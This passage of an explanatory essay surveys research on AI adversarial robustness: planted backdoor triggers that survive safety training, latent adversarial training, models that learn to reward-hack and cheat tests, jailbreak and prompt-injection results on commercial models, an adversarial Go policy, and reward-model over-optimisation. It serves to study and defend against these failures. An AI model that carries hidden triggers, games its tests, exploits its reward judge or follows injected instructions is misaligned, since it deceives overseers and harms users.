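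The team concluded that researchers shouldn't expect to achieve robustness easily, "while making lots of mistakes", but it didn't think it had shown that the method fails. That reading is fair, because a much larger model with weekly updates and better-instructed attackers could have done better on each of these points.

Its other criticism was of the choice of task. A classifier that doesn't understand a sentence can miss an injury by accident, which is a benign failure in Christiano's terms. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. The team wanted future experiments to use disasters that take skill to cause, such as breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information. A model able to do that should also be able to refrain from it.

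### Planted behaviours that survive training

In 2024, Hubinger and other researchers deliberately created a failure of that kind by training language models to behave normally until they encountered a trigger, such as a prompt indicating that the year was 2024, and then to behave harmfully. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behaviour could persist through standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the behaviour remained but was harder to notice.

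A plausible explanation is that the adversary finds inputs resembling the trigger, and training penalises the model for misbehaving on them. The model can avoid the penalty either by becoming harmless or by responding only to the exact trigger, and developers see the same clean test results in both cases. Christiano had anticipated this danger, using the example of a password that no outsider could guess. This is worse than a simple failure because the training gives developers a reason to trust a model that is still dangerous.

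Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They made a seven-billion-parameter language model produce a particular string of nonsense in response to each of eight keywords, then trained it further on text without the keywords. With some settings, adversarial training strengthened the connection between the keywords and the nonsense. Training with random internal disturbances sometimes did so too, so the adversary's search may not have been the cause.

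Both experiments show that the behaviour is hard to remove when the people doing the training don't know the trigger. Researchers planted the behaviour in both cases, so the experiments can't show how often it would arise by itself.

### Attacking a model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training, the method that Casper and colleagues were testing, is a way to reach such behaviour without the trigger. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Write the early layers as $f$ and the later ones as $g$, so that the model computes $g(f(x))$. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input $x$. Latent adversarial training changes the activations partway through:

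$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The program finds a change $\delta_i$ to the activations that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite it. Nobody expects real attackers to change the activations directly. The hope is that doing so in training will switch on a hidden fault without an input that triggers it, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the same hope. If the trigger is a password, this would mean imitating the password's effect on the activations without knowing the password.

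It is a practical method related to Hubinger's proposal. Many of the altered activations don't correspond to any possible input, so the adversary has more freedom than a real one would, and the model may have to handle situations that can't occur.

Casper and colleagues compared training on latent attacks with ordinary adversarial training in an image classifier. They planted faults in the classifier and also tested it with 18 kinds of attack that they hadn't used in training. They measured how well each method balanced ordinary accuracy and robustness. On the unfamiliar attacks, the improvement from latent attacks was 68% greater than from ordinary adversarial training. The advantage was also 68% on planted faults triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature of the photograph.

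Casper and colleagues got much weaker results on Redwood's injury data. Training against latent attacks did 1.1% better than ordinary adversarial training on passages that human attackers had written, and 1.0% better on planted faults. In text generation experiments, the better method for removing planted faults depended on the dataset. They also found their method less predictable and harder to set up, because the result depended on which layer they attacked and nobody had a principled way to choose the size of the changes.

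In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the adversary search for changes that produced a particular kind of harmful answer, rather than any change that spoiled a good one. They tested this on five language models in which other researchers had planted secret keywords. Each model normally gave harmless answers but gave harmful ones when its keyword appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues trained without the keywords and used a separate collection of harmful text to set the adversary's target.

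The table gives scores for three of the five models. Another model scored how safe their answers were, with higher scores meaning safer answers. "Preference training" teaches a model to favour the harmless one of two answers.

| Planted keyword | Keyword present, before training | Keyword present, after preference training | Keyword present, with latent attacks added | No keyword, with latent attacks added |
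|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Latent attacks helped far more than preference training alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem of planted behaviours that Hubinger's group had demonstrated. That claim is too strong, because the keyword still lowered the score in all three models, by almost four points in one of them. The researchers also knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was, whereas developers worried about an unknown bad aim would not. All the models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

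The same method helped against jailbreaks. One attack writes the start of the model's answer, so the model has to change course to refuse. Against one of Meta's Llama 3 models, it succeeded 48.8% of the time before further training, 13.5% after training in refusals, and 6.8% when the researchers added attacks on the model's internal activations to that training. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On an older Llama model, the method did about as well as a form of adversarial training that needed more than 700 times as much computation. But the researchers could still get past the defence with prompts written by hand, for instance by asking about the history of Molotov cocktails and then how to make one.

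Another of their experiments suggests that unwanted abilities often remain after training has suppressed them. The researchers trained models to forget potentially dangerous facts about biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without latent attacks and 59.9% in models trained with them. Latent attacks helped, but most of the knowledge still came back.

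### Reward hacking outside the training cases

Experiments in 2026 examined reward hacking, which is closer to a natural fault because the model learns it from an imperfect reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models which learned to cheat in a simple programming exercise also cheated on other programming problems. They cheated less often on a harder set, perhaps because harder problems are also more difficult to cheat on successfully. In some models, cheating began when real performance stopped improving, and in others real performance fell as cheating began.

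*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to limit the damage from reward hacking. The researchers gave models 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail. A model could still pass by making its program exit before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Earlier work had found that learning to cheat in this way can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers also trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned, hoping that the models would then cheat on the tests without becoming worse in other ways. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

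In these experiments, behaviour outside the training cases changed for the worse. The cheating spread, and the attempted remedy did not contain it. Neither experiment had an adversary that searched for failures so that developers could train against them, so neither directly tests Christiano's loop. But they suggest that developers can't assume a narrow lesson will affect only the cases it was meant for, or that a model will apply a broader lesson where they want it to.

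*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts DeepMind's 2017 gridworld games for language models and concludes that reward hacking results from optimising an imperfect measure with a capable model, rather than from particular training choices. Small games are weak evidence about large systems, but if the conclusion is right, we should expect the problem to continue, because training against each discovered trick would leave the incentive to find another.

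### What remains of Christiano's loop

Christiano's 2016 loop ends when the red team has failed many times in a row. Redwood's filter never came near that point, since contractors could still beat it about every half hour. That time would have to double about twelve more times before finding one failure took a year of full-time work. Later doublings could easily take more effort than the first.

Better models may remove some of the shortfall. The loop's guarantee assumes that the agent learns competently from each failure, and Redwood's classifier didn't. The language models of 2026 are much larger and would understand that a man whose eyes explode has been injured, so Redwood's result is poor evidence about how well they would learn from their failures.

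The planted behaviours are a more lasting problem because they resemble the disasters that Redwood's team wanted to study, in which a model does harm skilfully. A model that misbehaves when it sees a secret keyword already avoids the harmful behaviour when the keyword is absent, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why training fails to remove it. The adversary has to find the behaviour, and greater capability could make that harder by helping the model tell a test from real use. Latent attacks have made the search easier in small models when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

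The evidence therefore supports using a red team to find dangerous behaviour more than it supports training until the red team stops finding any. Christiano's 2018 survey warned that developers who repeatedly train against the faults their transparency tools reveal may remove only the faults they can understand. He thought that, unless developers were very confident in their methods, they should treat the discovery of one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

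## Whether more capable models become robust

If AI systems became robust simply by becoming more capable, developers wouldn't need a red team to find their dangerous behaviour. FAR.AI's 2023 essay, *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, gives a reason to expect robustness to come with capability. Adversarial examples may be a symptom of incompetence, and a system that recognised cats at least as well as people do, and in a similar way, should be no easier to fool than a person.

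FAR.AI doubted that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) arrived. It gave that a 20% chance, with a 45% chance of a solution later and a 35% chance that there would never be one. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still cause smaller losses.

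The expectation that more capable models become robust has weaker and stronger versions. Such models might make fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs, take more effort to attack, or leave attackers no practical way to make them fail. Developers could stop working on robustness only if they had good reason to expect the last of these.

### A poor Go player that beats a superhuman one

The board game Go is a favourable test for the expectation that more capable models become robust, because the best programs play it far better than people do. A program that learns Go by playing against itself always faces an opponent that plays to win, so its ordinary training already resembles adversarial training. Attackers are also limited to legal moves.

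Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program normally also searches through possible continuations before it moves. The adversary was a similar program trained only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network to predict the replies to its own moves, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

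The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this tactic with a handwritten rule and trained a second adversary, using less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This adversary won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo with enough search to be superhuman.

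The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays badly, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

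This is strong evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still make a mistake that a person would easily avoid. It's weaker evidence about AI in general, because KataGo only plays Go and Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### What deeper search and more training fixed

Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, 82% when it used a million and 72% when it used ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but the trend is clear. Using more than 2,000 times as many visits prevented about a quarter of the adversary's wins, and a move with ten million visits takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware. Search probably helps because the network misjudges the positions leading up to the capture,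 and search sometimes looks far enough ahead to reach it.

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as before, and it won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring attack.

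In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's ongoing training on ring positions. For the second, they trained a defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18% of its games against the latest adversary. For the third, they built a program with a transformer, a type of network that can directly compare distant parts of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that its original network might misjudge large rings because it processes the board in small patches.

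| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

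KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so weak play doesn't explain these failures. The adversary that beat the December 2023 version used a new trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing. All the other adversaries in the table used rings. To a person, the ring variations look much the same and are about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often lost to the next.

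The defences did increase the computation that some attacks needed. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the nine-round defender and rarely won once the defender searched more deeply. The last adversary from the nine rounds used 26% as much and still won often against very deep search. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so a faster way to find new attacks would remove the main limit on this kind of training.

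### How to measure a scaling law for robustness

A scaling law describes how a system's performance changes as developers increase its size, training data or computation. Ordinary performance is fairly easy to measure this way because the test stays the same, but robustness is harder because the attacker can also use more computation.

A larger model that withstands a ten-step attack may be more robust, or the attack may simply need twenty steps, which an attacker with slightly more resources could run. Testing one fixed model against ever stronger attacks ignores the fact that developers will have more resources for defence too. Researchers therefore have to vary the resources on both sides and ask how fast one side's must grow to keep up with the other's.

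Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this at FAR.AI. They measured the computation $A$ that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate and compared it with the computation $D$ that the developer has spent on adversarial training. If the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, then

$$A = c\,D^{s}.$$

When $s$ is 1, doubling the defence budget doubles the attacker's cost. If $s$ were 0.5, it would raise that cost by only about 41%. The constant $c$ sets how much an attack costs for a given defence budget.

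Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size they studied, so attackers gain an advantage when both sides double their compute. But larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from models with at most about 12 billion parameters. The slope also doesn't measure each side's total compute, because a developer trains a model once, while an attacker needs more compute for each new input unless one attack works on many.

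### Size, adversarial training and attack budgets

Howe and colleagues tested the expectation most directly by attacking models of different sizes that had not been trained to resist attacks. They adapted language models for simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. Their main attack added ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text and used the model's gradients to improve them one at a time. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a small model's ordinary mistakes didn't make it look less robust.

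Larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against the largest one. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier report on the project, found that chance differences in training, such as the random starting values, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

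Adversarial training had a much larger and more reliable effect. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to the training pool, and on several tasks five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. For one set of spam classifiers, an attack using a millionth of the compute of the model's original training succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, though the rate still rose smoothly as attackers used more compute.

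Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation because each example took more to process. They also adapted better to a modified attack. After training against attacks that added tokens at the end of the text, large models kept most of their protection when the tokens were inserted slightly earlier, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning.

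The larger chat models in the study also refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models' developers had already given them safety training, and larger models learn from it more efficiently. This explanation fits the classification results, but the study didn't test chat models without safety training. In these experiments, greater capability mostly made deliberate training more effective and was a poor substitute for that training.

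### Longer reasoning as a defence

Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them do more of it. Like a Go program's search, this uses more computation when the model runs but doesn't change the model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how it affected the robustness to attacks of two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

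In one test, the model received an arithmetic problem and some text it had been told to ignore. The attacker filled that text with worked examples whose answer was always 42. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also stopped hidden instructions on web pages from working in most settings. Zaremba and colleagues contrast this with larger training runs, which had done little for robustness without adversarial training.

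More reasoning also made o1-preview harder for human attackers to beat. Forty red-teamers attacked the model without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between took 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, so the benefit was uneven.

Longer reasoning didn't help against several other attacks:

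- **Harmless-looking requests.** An attacking program rewrote forbidden requests until they no longer showed any bad intent, for example by asking how people had done something in the past. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned.
- **Prompts that shorten the reasoning.** The researchers found a prompt that got o1-mini to reason less, after which other attacks worked better. It had less effect on o1-preview.
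- **Unproductive loops.** When a model reasoned for much longer than usual on a particular input, attacks succeeded more often. The researchers suggest that attackers could cause this on purpose.
- **Direct changes to the model's input numbers.** A model converts each token into a list of numbers. An attacker who could replace enough of those lists with any numbers at all soon succeeded nearly every time. Ordinary users can't do this, but someone with a copy of the model can.

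Zaremba and colleagues attribute the harmless-looking requests to a mismatch between their grading program and the models' rules, which may permit the answers. This is a reasonable defence of the models' reasoning, but it matters less to the public, because an attacker who gets useful information benefits equally whether the model misapplied the rules or the rules had a gap. More reasoning can help a model follow a clear rule, but it doesn't add rules that developers left out.

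*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in smaller, publicly available models. One model, QwQ-32B, was told in its prompt to ignore injected instructions. It ignored about 35% of them when limited to 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% when allowed 16,000. Longer reasoning did not clearly improve robustness to harmful requests.

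The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for forbidden material in the reasoning itself. As one model's reasoning limit rose, the share of prompt injection tests in which its reasoning contained no such material fell from about 90% to under 20%. If each token has a chance $p$ of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one leak in $L$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^L$, which grows with every token. This measure counts a leak even when the final answer is safe, so it matters a lot if the attacker wants a secret and can read the reasoning, but much less if the attacker wants the model to take an action.

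*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that these results are mixed because extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, so models that are already fairly robust gain the most. Differences in model size didn't explain the pattern. If this is right, longer reasoning adds to the benefit of adversarial training but won't make a model robust without that training.

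### Comparing generations of models

Companies improve a model's capability and safety training together, so a newer model's greater resistance to attacks doesn't by itself show that capability was the cause. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings, after removing the attacking models' refusals. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

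Safety training could outweigh this trend. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to jailbreak than expected from their test scores, but later Llama models lost that advantage. Vicuna, a model of similar size with little safety training, was notably easier to break than Llama 2. Panfilov and colleagues had no public figures for how much safety training each model had received, so part of the apparent effect of capability may come from newer models having received more safety training.

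In a spring 2025 competition, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 commercial models to break rules while working as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour tested. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

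More capable models were somewhat harder to attack on average, but the relationship was too inconsistent to rely on. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not proportionately more robust. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally and o3-mini hardly at all. These results are less encouraging than those from OpenAI's experiments, perhaps because the competitors could keep changing their attacks and the rules were less clear-cut than an instruction to ignore some text.

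System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now often include prompt injection results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers beat Anthropic's model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* credits both the model and the safeguards around it for the improvement over earlier models, and calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

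The robustness of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model was working in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Capability can't explain the difference between 0% and 78.6%, because the model was the same in both settings. These figures also can't be compared with those for Opus 4.5 to measure progress, because the tests were different.

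Later models haven't improved evenly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 resisted attacks on agents about as well as two earlier models. It scored between them on coding and computer-use tests but had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 more resistant to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6, but measured this partly with a new benchmark, which makes it hard to compare models over a longer period. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers addressed it directly but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

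OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some from human red-teamers, and refuses fewer harmless ones. This is evidence that a more capable model can be safer without simply refusing more, but the two models also differ in their training.

The effect of added safeguards is easier to isolate because developers can change them without changing the model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better when its chat service supplied safety instructions than when users reached the model without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. OpenAI strengthened GPT-5.6's defences against hackers by adding classifiers that examine the model's internal activations. Gains from such safeguards aren't evidence that models become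 more robust as they become more capable.

### Fewer mistakes and more expensive attacks

The evidence best supports the weakest version of the expectation, that more capable models fail less often on ordinary inputs. In Howe and colleagues' tests, accuracy on ordinary film reviews rose from 86.1% for the smallest model in one family to 95.5% for the largest. But a developer can't infer robustness from accuracy on ordinary inputs. In spam detection, even the smallest models were at least 98% accurate before anyone attacked them.

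The claim that attacks become harder is well supported where developers train against attacks, or where a model has a clear rule and enough time to apply it. The number of attempts is a useful measure of that difficulty, but it can mislead. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some test cases are much harder to break than others. An attacker who can choose the target would look for the easy ones.

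The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't support the claim that capable models leave attackers with no practical method. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them, which is plausible for people who rely on persuasion and clever wording. But their forecast assumes a human attacker has a fixed score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, and real attackers can use capable models themselves. KataGo's adversary also suggests that general ability can be a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. It played Go worse than an amateur, but it found a way to beat KataGo by practising against it.

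## Whether AI systems that judge other AI systems must be robust

A language model also trains against a fixed opponent, in a sense, when developers reward it for high scores from another model. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores, because people couldn't judge every answer. This makes reward hacking possible, which Amodei and colleagues warned about in 2016.

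### FAR.AI's argument

In March 2023, *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* turned this worry into a general argument about alignment. It distinguishes the main model, which will act in the world, from helper models, which train or check it. The argument has four steps:

1. Most proposals for aligning advanced AI depend on helpers.
2. Many of them reward the main model for whatever the helper approves, which gives it an incentive to exploit the helper's errors.
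3. A moderately well-funded attacker can exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task, and future helpers will probably be exploitable too.
4. The main model may therefore learn to satisfy the helper without doing what people want, and end up misaligned.

FAR.AI rated the danger for five methods, and called the ratings subjective.

| Method | How it works | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
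|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | The main model trains on the helper's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | AI systems help people judge work they can't check alone, for instance by debating it | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | The main model copies human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | A model trained by imitation consults copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the result | High | Low | Medium |
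| Auditing tools | The helper tests or inspects the main model but doesn't train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is safer because the main model isn't rewarded for finding strange inputs that a judge overrates, but it limits performance to roughly the human level. Auditing tools become riskier if a company responds to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again, because each attempt is another chance to pass by accident. The company probably will try again if the model was expensive.

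FAR.AI gives a 20% chance that someone solves robustness before transformative AI, which leaves an 80% chance that the helpers are still exploitable when that AI arrives. It gives a 45% chance that a solution comes later, because more money would go into the problem once much of the economy depended on AI, and AI could help researchers. Cryptography is an encouraging precedent, since codebreakers beat new ciphers for decades before designers produced some that have held up. FAR.AI gives a 35% chance that robustness is never solved, because attacks may keep improving as fast as defences.

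The weak point is between the third step and the fourth, because a determined attacker may be able to fool a helper with inputs that the main model would never produce in training. Experiments are needed to find out how far training actually goes in exploiting a helper.

### Reward-model over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

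At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the small reward model's score kept rising while true quality fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. A developer watching only the small model's score would have thought the system was still improving.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model's answers had moved from those it gave before this training. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, then true quality after reinforcement learning is approximately

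$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce quality. Quality peaks when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, the formula is $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

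Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues interpreted as greater robustness. They had expected a larger language model to exploit a reward model sooner, but one with six billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. This result is mildly reassuring, but they compared only two sizes and warned that the formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge.

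### Greenblatt's reply and Gleave's answer

In these experiments the reward model never changed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to FAR.AI's argument, saying that developers can keep collecting human feedback during training. When the main model starts exploiting an error in the reward model, people mark down the bad answers, and the reward model learns from the correction. It only has to be right about the answers that the current main model tends to give, not about every possible input.

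On this view, a less robust reward model needs more human judgments but doesn't make the method fail. Greenblatt expected that number to stay manageable, because larger models seemed to learn more from each judgment and companies had commercial reasons to improve that efficiency. He applied the same reasoning to debate and other forms of scalable oversight. He accepted that the people giving feedback must not be fooled, but considered that a different problem.

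Adam Gleave, who co-wrote FAR.AI's essay, agreed that enough rounds of correction would probably produce an accurate reward model, but he was unsure how many it would take. For example, if a bad answer can combine any of 30 tricks, a reward model that learns to recognise each trick separately might need about 30 corrections. One that needs a correction for every combination would need about a billion, and developers might as well have people score the answers instead.

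Gleave also pointed out that adversarial training deliberately searches for a model's errors and still leaves it vulnerable, so he saw no reason to expect corrections made during RLHF to work better. He was most concerned about training a model to far exceed human performance. That might take so many steps that the model would exploit the reward model before people could supply enough new judgments.

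Gleave and Greenblatt partly agreed. Gleave thought robustness was largely intractable and preferred methods that don't need it. Greenblatt thought there were other good reasons to improve robustness, but noted that weak robustness in the main model could be useful, because overseers might trick that model into revealing that it had already hacked a server.

### What repeated feedback achieves

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose developers retrain the reward model $k$ times, and the language model moves a distance $d/k$ in each round. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, true quality becomes

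$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The highest achievable quality is then proportional to $k$, so ten rounds could produce ten times the improvement of one. This is much closer to Greenblatt's expectation than to Gleave's fear. But Gao and colleagues hadn't tested the assumptions, and they expected the formula to fail when the rounds became too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the process for four rounds, again using a large reward model in place of people. After one round, heavy optimisation made the language model worse than it had been at the start. With repeated feedback, its quality stayed above its starting level, provided the researchers reset the model to its original state before each round. Training each new reward model on all the judgments collected so far gave the best results. However, gains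 were small after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every design.

When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's language model, it never recovered from its early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. This supports Gleave's suggested precaution of returning the main model to an earlier checkpoint whenever people discover that it has exploited the reward model. The experiment isn't a fair test of Greenblatt's claim, because every round ran for 6,000 steps and a careful developer would have stopped sooner. The models were also small, with 410 million parameters for the language model and at most 160 million for the reward models.

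Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed about how quickly the need for human judgments grows, and no one has settled the question. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but saw no clear pattern, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they identified no explicit law for this effect.

Greenblatt had also mentioned direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. If the danger came from having a reward model to exploit, this should remove it. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain but be harder to see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports his view. Answers got better and then worse with further training, much as with a separate reward model, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results. GPT-4 judged the quality of the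 answers, so the measurement also relied on an AI judge.

### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Greenblatt's argument works best when the main model stays close to answers that people have recently judged. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis explains why going further is risky. A program that judges whether an action looks good may be right on almost all natural inputs but still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones.

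Davis gives the example of a network that learned to distinguish points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space with many dimensions. It made no mistakes on ten million random points. Yet most of its decision boundary was in the wrong place, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres that random testing had missed.

Davis was cautiously hopeful about fixing such errors. When researchers altered pictures to fool adversarially trained image classifiers, they often changed what people saw too, at least at a brief glance. The classifiers' remaining errors were therefore closer to human ones.

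One reader objected in the comments that adversarial training needs limits on the attacker and a source of correct answers. An advanced AI searching for ways to achieve a goal has no obvious limits, and people can supply answers only slowly and may make exploitable errors. Another reader doubted that every useful category has a boundary smooth enough to learn, since a tiny change to a business plan, for instance, might decide whether the business succeeds.

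A reader also objected to a hopeful comparison in the essay. Image generators draw realistic faces without leaving out the nostrils, which might suggest that AI systems can learn human values without missing anything. The reader replied that a generator asked for a typical face isn't searching for an extreme, and imagined a video game in which random button presses almost never beat the first boss. A model could study a million random games without seeing a win, so it would have to guess what a winning game looks like.

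The same reader noted that companies want AI to find solutions nobody has thought of. A good new solution and an exploit of the judge may both look unlike anything in the training data, so keeping the main model close to familiar answers reduces the risk of exploits but also loses some of the new solutions.

### How training finds a judge's errors

By 2025, developers often used general-purpose language models as judges, but very simple tricks could fool them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, as correct up to 35% of the time. Judges retrained on examples of such tricks were almost never fooled by them.

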